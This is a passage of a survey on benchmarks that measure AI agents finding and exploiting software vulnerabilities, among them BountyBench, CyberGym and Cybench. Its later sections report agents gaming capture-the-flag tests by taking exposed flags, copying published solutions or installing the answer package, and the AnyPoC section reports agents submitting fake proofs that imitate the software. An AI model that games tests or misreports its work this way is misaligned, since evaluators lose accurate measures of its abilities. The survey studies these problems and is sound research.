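Five models together found 13 distinct bugs in six programs, and Shi and colleagues confirmed the bugs by hand. A preview version of Qwen3.8-Max found seven, GLM-5.2 five, Kimi-K2.6 four, DeepSeek-V4-Pro two and Qwen3.7-Max none. This order roughly matches the order of pass rates with feedback. It matches the order without feedback less well, because Qwen3.7-Max passed more tasks from source code alone than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 did. The results are some evidence that the branch tasks are a useful proxy for finding bugs, though five models and 13 bugs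 are a small sample.

The bugs could be crashes, hangs, memory leaks or wrong results, so some may have no security consequences. Because every agent had feedback in this mode, the experiment does not show how many bugs the same agents would have found by only reading the code.

### Code that passes static checks and fails when run

Running code can also reveal vulnerabilities that static tools miss. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) started with 1,355 Python samples from three collections of security-related code. Two rule-based scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, found nothing wrong with 654 of them. An agent built on the small model GPT-5.4 nano read those samples and flagged 394 suspected vulnerabilities in 235 of them. A second agent, built on the same model, tried to demonstrate each one by running the code in an isolated container.

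The agent confirmed flaws in 83 samples, or 12.7% of those the scanners had passed. Counting partial demonstrations raises the total to 95 samples, or 14.5%. The agent confirmed 120 of the 394 suspected flaws and partly confirmed 20. It failed to trigger 208 and reached no conclusion about 46. A failure to trigger a flaw does not prove that the code is safe, especially as the containers had no network access.

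The 12.7% figure is weak evidence about ordinary software because 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws come from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky code. In SecurityEval, the only hand-curated collection, the agent confirmed two of 37 suspected flaws. No person checked the verdicts, and a model that wrongly flags a flaw may also wrongly confirm it.

The study also shows less about the limits of static analysis than its title suggests. The "static pass" refers to two rule-based scanners, and a language model had already identified every confirmed flaw by reading the code. The second agent confirmed all 29 suspected cases of weak random numbers. As Pourleyli and colleagues note, this often meant only showing that the program used a generator unsuitable for security, which a reader can see in the source. The samples that the model considered safe were never run, so the experiment could not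 find flaws that only running the code would reveal.

### Removing false alarms

False alarms were a major problem for the code reviewers in the previous section, and running the program seems an obvious way to reduce them. Korda and Evron's *OpenAnt* (2026) reports how many suspected flaws are removed at each stage of a process that does this. OpenAnt is an open-source tool from the security company Knostic, where both authors work. They ran it on eight projects, including WordPress and OpenSSL, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

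OpenAnt first narrowed 64,132 functions to 586 that seemed open to attack, and a model flagged 376 of these as potentially vulnerable. The model then reasoned about whether a remote attacker with no special access could use each flaw to harm someone else, which left 190. The system then generated a test for each remaining flaw and ran it in a container.

| Result of running the test | Flaws | Share of the 190 |
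|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 144 | 75.8% |
| Inconclusive | 24 | 12.6% |
| Not reproduced | 13 | 6.8% |
| Error in the test | 8 | 4.2% |
| Blocked | 1 | 0.5% |

Reasoning removed 186 of the 376 suspected flaws, while running the tests gave evidence against only 14. Even if all 46 flaws that the tests did not reproduce were false alarms, testing would have removed only about a quarter as many as reasoning did. But the order of the stages favours reasoning, which came first and could remove the easy cases. Korda and Evron did not run tests on the 186 dismissed flaws, so it is unclear how many were real.

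Execution did provide evidence for 144 flaws. The strength of that evidence depends on the tests, which the system wrote itself. OpenAI uses a similar step in its code reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, false positive rates fell by more than half during the product's trial period. But the company improved several parts of the system during that time and does not say how much of the drop came from running code.

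Being able to run a program does not make an agent a reliable judge of its own findings. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 192 bug reports about seven large programs, including Firefox and SQLite. Half of the reports were genuine and half were false. For each report, the agent had to produce a working proof of concept or say that this was impossible. Both agents could run the software, but Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the false reports and Codex failed to reject 85%. Instead, they submitted proofs that did not demonstrate the bug. Some of these proofs were separate programs that imitated the software's behaviour without running the code in question.

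The researchers then added a stage that checks the report against the source code before any attempt at a proof, and another that independently reruns and examines the finished proof. With these stages, the two agents rejected 85% and 96% of the false reports. About 72% of the rejections came from the initial check against the source code. These rates probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, because it had already rejected half of the test's false reports in earlier use.

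The stricter process also produced more valid proofs for genuine reports, up from 43 to 62 of 96 with Claude Code and from 47 to 61 with Codex. But it rejected 28 of the genuine reports with Claude Code and 33 with Codex, compared with two and nine for the plain agents. A maintainer who discarded every report the system rejected would throw away about three in ten real bugs.

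## BountyBench and CyberGym: detecting, triggering and exploiting flaws in real projects

The agents in the AnyPoC study started from a bug report. An agent given only a repository has to find the flaw before it can demonstrate it. BountyBench and CyberGym, two benchmarks built from real projects, let evaluators vary how much they tell an agent about the same flaw.

### Three tasks on the same 40 flaws

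Many software projects run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. In May 2025, Zhang, Ji and colleagues, in *BountyBench*, turned 40 vulnerabilities that had earned such payments into test tasks. The awards ranged from $10 to $30,485. The flaws come from 25 open-source systems, including the web framework Django, the file-transfer tool curl and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The researchers set up each system in working order, with its servers and databases, and wrote three tasks:

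- In Detect, the agent gets the code and access to the running system, and has to find a vulnerability on its own.
- In Exploit, it also gets the bounty report, and has to exploit the flaw described there.
- In Patch, it has to repair a particular flaw without breaking the system.

BountyBench's Detect task requires the agent to submit a working exploit, not just a diagnosis. The evaluator runs the exploit against the current version of the system and against repaired versions. The submission passes if the exploit works on the current version and fails on at least one repaired version, or if it makes the running system fail a health check, such as a test of the server or the database.

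One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Its code for deleting a project did not check that the user had permission to delete it, the same kind of mistake as the one on the clinic's website. A Detect submission for this flaw passes only if it deletes another user's project in the original version but not in the repaired one, so a correct explanation of the missing check is not enough.

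Agents had up to three attempts at each task. The table shows the share of the 40 tasks that each agent passed. The "custom" agents all use a scaffold that the researchers wrote.

| Agent | Published | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | May 2025 | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex (o4-mini) | May 2025 | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | May 2025 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
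| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | May 2025 | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Codex (o3) | Later version | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom, o3 | Later version | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | Later version | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

The researchers later added two more models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, which did not raise the top score on any task.

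Claude Code and Codex were much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them, and the scaffold seems to account for much of the difference. With o3, the Patch score was 90% in Codex and 35% in the custom scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired more flaws in Claude Code than in the custom scaffold but exploited fewer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the coding products' file-editing tools help with repairs but do little for exploits. Refusals may also have lowered Codex's scores. According to the later version of *BountyBench*, Codex refused on safety grounds 11.2% of the time with o4-mini and 14.1% with o3.

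### Why the agents exploited more flaws than they detected

Every agent exploited far more flaws than it detected. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 27 of the 40 and detected two. This looks odd if exploiting is a later and harder stage of an attack than finding. But both tasks end with a working exploit, and an agent in Detect has to do the finding as well. Its chance of passing is roughly

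P(detect) = P(find) × P(exploit, once found).

If an agent exploits the flaws it finds as often as the flaws it reads about, the custom Claude agent found about 7% of the flaws (5.0 / 67.5) and Codex with o3 found about 26% (12.5 / 47.5). These estimates are rough. They may be too low because the Exploit task also supplies a program that checks for success, which probably makes exploiting a flaw easier than in Detect. But the flaws that agents find unaided may also be easier to exploit, which would make the estimates too high.

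BountyBench connects its Detect and Exploit tasks through four levels of information. At the first, the agent gets no hint. At the second, it gets the general type of weakness, such as a particular kind of authorization bypass. The third adds the title of the bounty report, which for Lunary names the action that the flaw permits. The fourth provides the whole report, which makes the task the same as Exploit.

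Together, the eight agents detected flaws with awards totaling $5,825 without a hint and $8,830 with the first hint, the type of weakness. These totals count each flaw only once. Results for individual agents were erratic. Codex with o3 rose from $3,720 to $6,630, but Codex with o4-mini fell from $2,400 to $1,475. Successes were so few and awards so unequal that one flaw can change an agent's total a great deal.

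All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reported results for a newer one, Gemini 3 Pro. The model detected 5% of the flaws when run in each of two existing scaffolds and 20% when run in the researchers' own system, while its Exploit scores ranged from 45% to 65%. The gap between detection and exploitation was slightly smaller in relative terms than for the earlier models, but still large.

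Agents do far better when they only have to point out a flaw and have little code to search. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), four leading agents, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each found about three quarters of the vulnerabilities that code changes had introduced. A reviewer knows roughly where to look and does not have to deliver an exploit, so this result isn't comparable to a Detect score. The paper also shows that newer models are better at finding flaws. With the same scaffold and reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. Even so, all eight agents in the study missed the same 23 flaws.

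### How CyberGym tests for a crash

CyberGym covers a narrower range of flaws than BountyBench but includes far more of them. Wang and colleagues took its 1,507 vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source projects. Nearly all are errors in how C and C++ programs handle memory. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, while the median description of a flaw is 24 words long.

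CyberGym uses sanitizers to decide whether an input has triggered a flaw. Sanitizers are checks that a compiler adds to a program so that it stops with an error report as soon as it misuses memory. In the main task, an input succeeds if it causes a sanitizer error in the old version of the program but not in the repaired one. After each input, the agent sees what the program does and may try again.

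Extra information helps here too, though by less than in BountyBench. In the OpenHands scaffold, GPT-4.1 got the following results at CyberGym's four levels.

| What the agent gets | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Source code only | 3.5% |
| Plus a description of the flaw (the main task) | 9.4% |
| Plus a trace of the crash | 13.1% |
| Plus the patch and the repaired code | 17.1% |

GPT-4.1 scored 0% on BountyBench's Detect task and 55% on Exploit, where it had a report of the flaw. On CyberGym, it triggered only about a sixth of the flaws even when given the patch. Some of the gap between the two benchmarks may come from the number of attempts and the scaffolds, but the flaws also differ in kind. The largest group in BountyBench, with 14 of the 40 flaws, is broken access control, where a single well-formed request may be enough. An agent working on a CyberGym task often has to construct a file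 that the program accepts as valid almost to the end and then mishandles.

Success in CyberGym depends heavily on how long the input file that triggers the flaw has to be. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55.3% of the tasks whose reference input is under 10 bytes, but only about 10% to 15% of those whose reference input is longer than 100 bytes, which make up 65.7% of the benchmark. Most of the work on these longer tasks remains after an agent knows where the mistake is, whereas finding the mistake seems to be most of the work for many of the flaws in BountyBench.

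### From 22% to 86%

Scores on CyberGym's main task have risen quickly.

| Model | Score | How the score was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues, all tasks, extended reasoning off |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | Wang and colleagues, 300 tasks, high reasoning effort |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | Anthropic, all tasks, one attempt each |
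| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | OpenAI |

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview score on April 7, 2026, in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks. The details of that run and the Opus 4.5 score come from the website Tech Jack Solutions, and the Opus 4.6 score comes from another website, Unimon. The last three figures in the table come from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, which covered OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026. Open-weight models were not far behind. LLM Stats, which collects benchmark results, listed GLM-5.1 at 68.7%.

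Testing a model on the 300-task subset instead of all 1,507 tasks probably makes little difference to its score, although Tech Jack Solutions warns against comparing the two. Wang and colleagues drew the subset at random, and with extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.7% on it and 17.9% on the full set.

Differences in how many steps and how much reasoning agents were allowed are a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues stopped each agent after 100 steps, and raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased its score from 7.7% to 22.0%. If the developers allowed their own models more steps or more reasoning, part of the rise since then comes from the extra computation. This is unlikely to explain most of a fourfold increase, but nobody has published results for the older models under the newer limits.

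Newer models may also have seen the answers in training. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's success rate on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. But the most recent flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025. The models of 2026 were presumably trained on data from after that date, so CyberGym has no later flaws with which to repeat the check.

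The top scores are now too close to rank the models. If OpenAI and Anthropic each ran all 1,507 tasks once, chance could produce a gap of about 2.7 percentage points between two equally good models (at the 95% level). Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 1.3 points, and GPT-5.5-Cyber leads Mythos 5 by 1.8. Comparing the models task by task would be more precise, but the companies have not released the results needed to do so.

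Two models can tie on a nearly saturated benchmark even when one is more capable. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was still much better at developing exploits.

### Reading the code against running it

Co-RedTeam is a system for finding and exploiting flaws, built by He and colleagues, most of them at Google. They compared Co-RedTeam on both benchmarks with methods that can only read code and with other methods that can also run it. All the results below use Gemini 3 Pro.

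| Method | Can it run code? | BountyBench Detect | BountyBench Exploit | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, without tools | No | 0.0% | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| VulTrail | No | 0.0% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| RepoAudit | No | 2.5% | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| OpenHands | Yes | 5.0% | 45.0% | 20.2% |
| BountyBench's custom scaffold | Yes | 5.0% | 47.5% | 21.5% |
| Co-RedTeam | Yes | 20.0% | 65.0% | 37.3% |

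Every method that could run code beat every method that could not, on all three tasks. He et al. take this as evidence that feedback from execution is critical. But RepoAudit, which could not run code, trailed OpenHands, which could, by 20 percentage points on BountyBench's Exploit task and by only about two on CyberGym. The methods also differ in much more than whether they can run code. VulTrail did worse on both Exploit and CyberGym than the bare model, which could not run code either, so something other than a lack of execution must have lowered its scores.

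The researchers also ran a better-controlled test with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which they removed only Co-RedTeam's ability to run code.

| Task | With execution | Without execution |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench Detect | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| BountyBench Exploit | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| CyberGym | 31.5% | 14.3% |

No other part of the system mattered as much. The loss was 17 points on CyberGym, about the same as the average gain from feedback in SWE-Test, and 47.5 points on BountyBench's Exploit task. The loss may be larger on BountyBench because many of its exploits involve a live server whose state the agent can't read from the code, while a CyberGym answer is a single input that an agent can sometimes get right from the source code. The experiment may also exaggerate the value of execution in general, because He and colleagues designed the system around it, and a system built only for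 reading might have done better without it.

Without execution, the system went from five detected flaws to none on the Detect task, but it still had to submit a working exploit. It may have identified some flaws correctly and then written exploits that failed because it couldn't test them. The same applies to VulTrail and RepoAudit, which were designed to report flaws. Their scores of 0% and 2.5% are therefore weak evidence of how well agents find vulnerabilities by static analysis. The project-scale study by Li and colleagues is better evidence of that.

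### How much a crash proves

CyberGym counts a crash as a success, but an attacker usually needs more than that. The crash may occur only because a sanitizer stops the program at the first misuse of memory, and the same input may have no visible effect on the version people install. The errors in CyberGym also vary widely in severity. Some let an attacker overwrite memory, while others, such as using a null pointer, usually only crash the program.

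A model that scores 85% on CyberGym might therefore be able to take control of many of the programs or none of them. The benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure the steps after a crash, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes both among its security tests.

BountyBench's Exploit task comes closer to measuring real harm, since it checks for an effect such as a deleted project. But five of the 40 flaws only let an attacker exhaust a system's resources, and an agent gets the same credit for slowing down a server as for running its own code on it.

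### Real flaws that earn no credit

CyberGym credits only one flaw per task, so it can understate what an agent found, as can the lists used to score code review. Wang and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, agents produced 759 inputs that still crashed the repaired version, in 60 projects. Of these, 35 also crashed the latest version. Those 35 inputs led to the previously unknown vulnerabilities already mentioned (ten in the paper's introduction, nine in its detailed count), which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

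The main comparison of 11 models involved 16,577 attempts. Counting the 759 inputs as successes would have raised the models' average score by at most 4.6 percentage points, and by that much only if each input came from a different attempt in this comparison. The average was 5.8%, so the rule could have excluded a large share of the early models' successes. It matters less for the latest models, because one that scores 83% could gain at most 17 points, but gains within that margin could still change the models' ranking.

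The rule is hardest to defend at the level where agents get only the source code, because without a description they can't know which of a project's flaws will earn credit. So GPT-4.1's score of 3.5% at that level is a poor measure of its ability to find vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran an open search, in which any new flaw counted, on the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed seven distinct zero-days. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which yielded 22 zero-days, including four that GPT-4.1 had also found. Because GPT-5 also does better on the main task, the researchers conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, though a comparison of only two models is weak evidence for that.

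BountyBench's Detect task is less strict, because an agent can succeed by exploiting any listed flaw present in that version of the system or by causing a health check to fail. An exploit for an unlisted flaw that leaves the health checks intact earns no credit. This also affects the precision that He and colleagues report for Detect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 14.3% of the vulnerabilities Co-RedTeam reported matched a listed one. Some of the others may have been real, but the researchers do not report checking them by hand.

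## Cybench: capture-the-flag tasks from first results to saturation

In capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), the attacker's goal is always to obtain a hidden string, the flag. The organiser puts it where only someone who exploits a deliberate weakness should be able to reach it. A task counts as solved when the right string is submitted, whereas BountyBench has to check for a different effect in each task, such as a deleted project. Security competitions have long used CTFs, so evaluators of language models had a large stock of ready-made tasks with known solutions.

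AI developers have widely used *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Hack The Box supplied 17 of the tasks, SekaiCTF 12, GlacierCTF nine and HKCERT two.

### How a task works

The agent works at a Linux command line with a short description of the task and some starter files. Some tasks also include a server that the agent can reach only over the network. In these tasks, it often gets a copy of the server's source code with a dummy flag in place of the real one, so it can find the flaw by reading the code but has to attack the running server to get the real flag and pass. The agent also passes if the flag appears in the output of any of its commands, however it got there.

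Cybench has two modes. In unguided mode, the agent has to capture the flag without further help. In guided mode, it first answers a series of smaller questions, called subtasks. One task involves a login page that requires several one-time codes. The first of its five subtasks asks which file contains the account credentials, the second asks which file contains the flaw, and the last asks for the flag. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly, including the last, which gave it a subtask score of 80% and a full pass in guided mode. It failed to identify the file with the flaw, but the next question named that file, so a guided pass can include help with finding the flaw.

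Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first team took to solve it in the original competition. These times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. A typical professional would need longer, because the times come from the fastest of many teams (4,493 took part in the Hack The Box event). Zhang and colleagues had to estimate some of the times, including those for both HKCERT tasks, which they inferred from chat announcements.

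### Files and servers in one total

The tasks fall into six categories. The last column of the table counts successes in the original experiment, in which eight models each made one unguided attempt at every task.

| Category | Tasks | What the agent works on | Shortest first solve time | Successful attempts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 16 | Files in some tasks, a server in others | 5 minutes | 14 of 128 (11%) |
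| Web security | 8 | A running website, often with its source code | 6 minutes | 2 of 64 (3%) |
| Reverse engineering | 6 | Mainly a compiled program | 2 minutes | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| Forensics | 4 | Mainly files, memory dumps or recorded traffic | 4 minutes | 2 of 32 (6%) |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | Varies | 84 minutes | 0 of 32 |
| Exploitation | 2 | Vulnerable software, usually on a server | 42 minutes | 0 of 16 |

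On Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page, one sample forensics task supplies a saved email and asks for the flag hidden in it, while a sample web task supplies a site's source files and the address of a running copy.

An agent that solved only the reverse engineering and forensics tasks, which together number ten, would score 25%. An agent that solved only the ten web security and exploitation tasks would get the same score but would have shown much more ability to attack a running system. The file-based tasks can also involve more than static analysis, because the agent may run a program it has received or write code to decrypt a message.

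The category scores mostly reflect task difficulty, so they are weak evidence that the models of 2024 were better with files than with servers. No model solved an unguided task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, and every miscellaneous and exploitation task had a first solve time well above that. Among the 11 tasks at or below 11 minutes, models succeeded in 13 of 16 attempts at reverse engineering, 14 of 32 at cryptography, 2 of 16 at web security and 2 of 24 at forensics. Forensics relies mainly on files and had the lowest success rate of the four, so these results show no clear gap between working with files and working with servers.

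### From 17.5% to 100%

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided score in the 2024 paper, solving seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%), while GPT-4o solved five (12.5%). Guidance raised GPT-4o's score to 17.5% and lowered Claude's to 15.0%. The hardest task's first solve time was 136 times that of the hardest task any model solved unguided.

These agents could take only 15 actions per unguided task and could see only their last three steps. Zhang and colleagues cite a joint test by the US and British government institutes that gave a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100 steps in a different scaffold. The later version averaged 26.5% and solved a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes. More memory alone did not help, since the original version scored 15.0% when the researchers let it see its whole history.

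Scores were still low in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3-mini led Princeton University's independent *Cybench* leaderboard with 25.0%. According to the website AI World, the scores of Anthropic's Opus 4 models rose through the 60% and 70% ranges over successive releases. In April 2026, Anthropic published scores for four of its models on 35 of the tasks, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

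| Model | Score | Tasks | Attempts behind the score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 40 | One per task | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5% | 40 | Average of two runs | Princeton University |
| o3-mini | 25.0% | 40 | One per task | Princeton University |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 35 | Average of 30 per task | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 35 | Average of 30 per task | Anthropic |
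| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 35 | Average of 30 per task | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 35 | Average of 10 per task | Anthropic |

All of these are single-attempt success rates (pass@1), even where Anthropic averaged over many trials. Its earlier system card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, used a much more lenient measure, pass@30, which counts a task as solved if at least one of 30 attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten would solve a task by this measure about 96% of the time. According to AI World, Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on pass@30. The April figures show that its single-attempt rate was almost as high. Those figures may differ from older published ones because Anthropic found that its grader had marked some correct submissions wrong.

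Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its trials. Ten successes in ten trials on a single task are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 74% (at the 95% level), although it's unlikely that many tasks had a rate that low. Anthropic left out five tasks because of infrastructure problems. If the model had failed all five, its score on the full benchmark would have been 87.5%.

### Why Anthropic set the test aside

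Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview got the same score on Cybench, although Mythos Preview did much better on CyberGym. An outside tester also found that Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert more than ten hours.

Anthropic therefore called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models and said it was considering whether to report CTF results at all. It considers CyberGym and tests on real software better measures of ability. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a commercial interest in making this claim, but Anthropic's scores are consistent with it.

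The perfect scores did not by themselves trigger stronger protections. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its safety framework had no formal threshold for cyber capability. Anthropic used Cybench for general coverage and relied on custom network challenges as its key indicators of catastrophic risk.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Solving all of Cybench requires a wide range of security skills. Some tasks use real vulnerabilities from deployed software, and the first human team to solve the hardest one took about a day. If agents obtain the flags as intended, a perfect score is good evidence that they won't fail for lack of basic technique.

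The tasks are still much smaller than most real targets. Zhang and colleagues note that a CTF task typically involves a few files of tens to hundreds of lines, while CyberGym's projects are far larger. Competitions last only a few days, so organisers choose problems that a team can solve in that time.

The agent also knows that an exploitable flaw exists, so it has reason to keep looking when the code seems sound. Someone searching ordinary software lacks that assurance, since there may be nothing to find. No Cybench task has "this program is safe" as its correct answer, so the score doesn't measure false alarms, which RealVuln's traps and JITVul's repaired functions do test.

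Nobody watches the target for suspicious activity or blocks the agent, either, and the agent usually has no network of other machines to cross. These omissions can matter a lot. Despite its perfect score, Mythos Preview failed to complete an outside tester's simulation of an industrial control environment, and it found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that later models have done better on simulated networks.

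CAIBench, a wider collection of more than 10,000 items, includes some of what Cybench lacks. It combines CTF tasks with attack-and-defence contests, cyber ranges, knowledge tests and privacy tasks. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAIBench's developers found that a model's security knowledge did not translate into ability to attack or defend. A single total score for such a mixed collection would be even harder to interpret than Cybench's.

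### Flags obtained without an attack

A correct flag does not prove that the agent carried out the attack. The agent may have found the flag in the test environment, remembered it from training or copied it from a published solution. In early Cybench runs, one agent got into the task server through the software that hosted it, and another found the flag in data left over from the set-up. The developers had to fix these problems.

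Milner and colleagues checked how often this happens with recent models. They ran six, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from four benchmarks, with a limit of $3 per attempt. For each of the 1,056 flags recovered, they traced where it first appeared and whether a real attack came before it. Two language models labelled the steps, and security researchers re-judged a 10% sample without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" labels and 86.7% of the labels for flags obtained from the target without a demonstrated attack.

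| Benchmark | Attempts that recovered a flag | Share of those flags with a demonstrated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Hack The Box tasks | 87% | 81% |
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |

*Each figure is the median of the six models.*

Across all four benchmarks, 72.9% of the flags followed a demonstrated attack. Another 10.9% had no visible attack, but people confirmed that the model had worked out the answer in its reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, a share that rose to 31.0% on Cybench. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cases may be legitimate, because the intended solution to an easy task can look like a shortcut.

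The first human team to solve Robust CBC, a Cybench task, took nearly 25 hours. All six models recovered its flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the flag was directly exposed. If other developers' copies of the task also expose the flag, solving it is not evidence of exceptional skill in cryptography.

The 36% recovery rate on Cybench is surprisingly far below Anthropic's 100%. Some of the models in the study were newer than Opus 4.6, so lack of ability probably isn't the main reason. The cost limit and the scaffold may have held them back, and the test environment had faults. In one web task, Opus 4.8 could not reach the server, so it took the flag from the organisers' solution, which it found on a public website. Whether a benchmark looks saturated can therefore depend on the laboratory's set-up.

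*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, found even more shortcuts. It audited every run of 22 models on 23 offensive security tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of attempts on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, which left 26.1% of attempts as legitimate solutions. Explicitly warning the models that cheating would be penalized greatly reduced it, but eight models still had passes that involved cheating.

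Kouremetis contrasts his result with a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NIST's covers all runs and his 37.1% covers only passes. But cheated passes made up about 15% of all his baseline runs, around fifty times NIST's rate. Differences in tasks, models and internet access may account for much of the gap. He also points out that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reported near-perfect Cybench scores without an audit for cheating, so readers cannot tell how many of those flags followed a real attack.

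### Contamination and new tasks

Published solutions can also enter a model's training data, which is called contamination. This was a small problem for the first Cybench results, because nearly all the successes were on tasks released after the model's training data ended, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the exception. By 2026, the tasks had been public for at least two years, along with solution scripts that the benchmark's developers had written.

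Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, tried to measure the effect by entering agents in live competitions with unpublished problems. They ran three older models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two scaffolds and allowed three attempts per problem. The agents solved 6.3% of the problems in five competitions from 2025 and 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench, a collection from a university-level competition held between 2017 and 2023. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets of problems.

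Contamination could explain this gap, but so could a difference in difficulty. Ratings from a competition-tracking site suggest that the two sets are about equally hard, though the ratings are for whole events and are a weak guide to individual problems. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues told agents not to use prior knowledge of the problem, and the number solved fell from 49 to 35 of 360. That drop could be due to chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using what they knew in legitimate ways.

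Looking up answers during a test is easier to prove. With a web search tool, one scaffold's success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying a flag directly. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers.

There is also evidence against a large contamination effect. *AICrypto* (2025) compared models' results on 85 cryptography CTF tasks that had official solutions online and 65 that did not. Models tended to do worse on those with solutions online. However, organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard problems, which could hide some benefit from having seen the solutions.

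In the audit by Milner and colleagues, only 17 of the 1,056 flags came from memory or an outside source, compared with 151 that were directly exposed. One of the remembered flags was from InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the right flag. The count of 17 probably understates contamination, because a model that remembered the method of a published solution and then carried it out would be counted as having made a genuine attack.

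Memorised flags therefore seem to account for a small part of high CTF scores, but the effect of memorised methods is unknown. Contamination is unlikely to explain most of the rise in Cybench scores, because the same models have improved on other kinds of test and found previously unknown flaws in real software.

New tasks avoid the problem but have drawbacks. A live competition ends after a few days, so evaluators can't repeat the test under the same conditions or give it to later models. Private tasks can stay in use longer, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair or work properly. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic described private challenges that it built with expert partners and intended to be substantially harder than public ones.

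Scores on one private test are still far from saturation. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on November 25, 2026, covers 100 unpublished web and API targets (an API is an interface that other programs use). Agents get no source code or hints and must complete four stages on each target. Claude Opus 5 leads with 22 solved. The company behind the test sells training environments for AI security, so it benefits if models appear to have much left to learn. BB Arena lists no result for Mythos Preview, so the 22% here and the 100% on Cybench come from different models.

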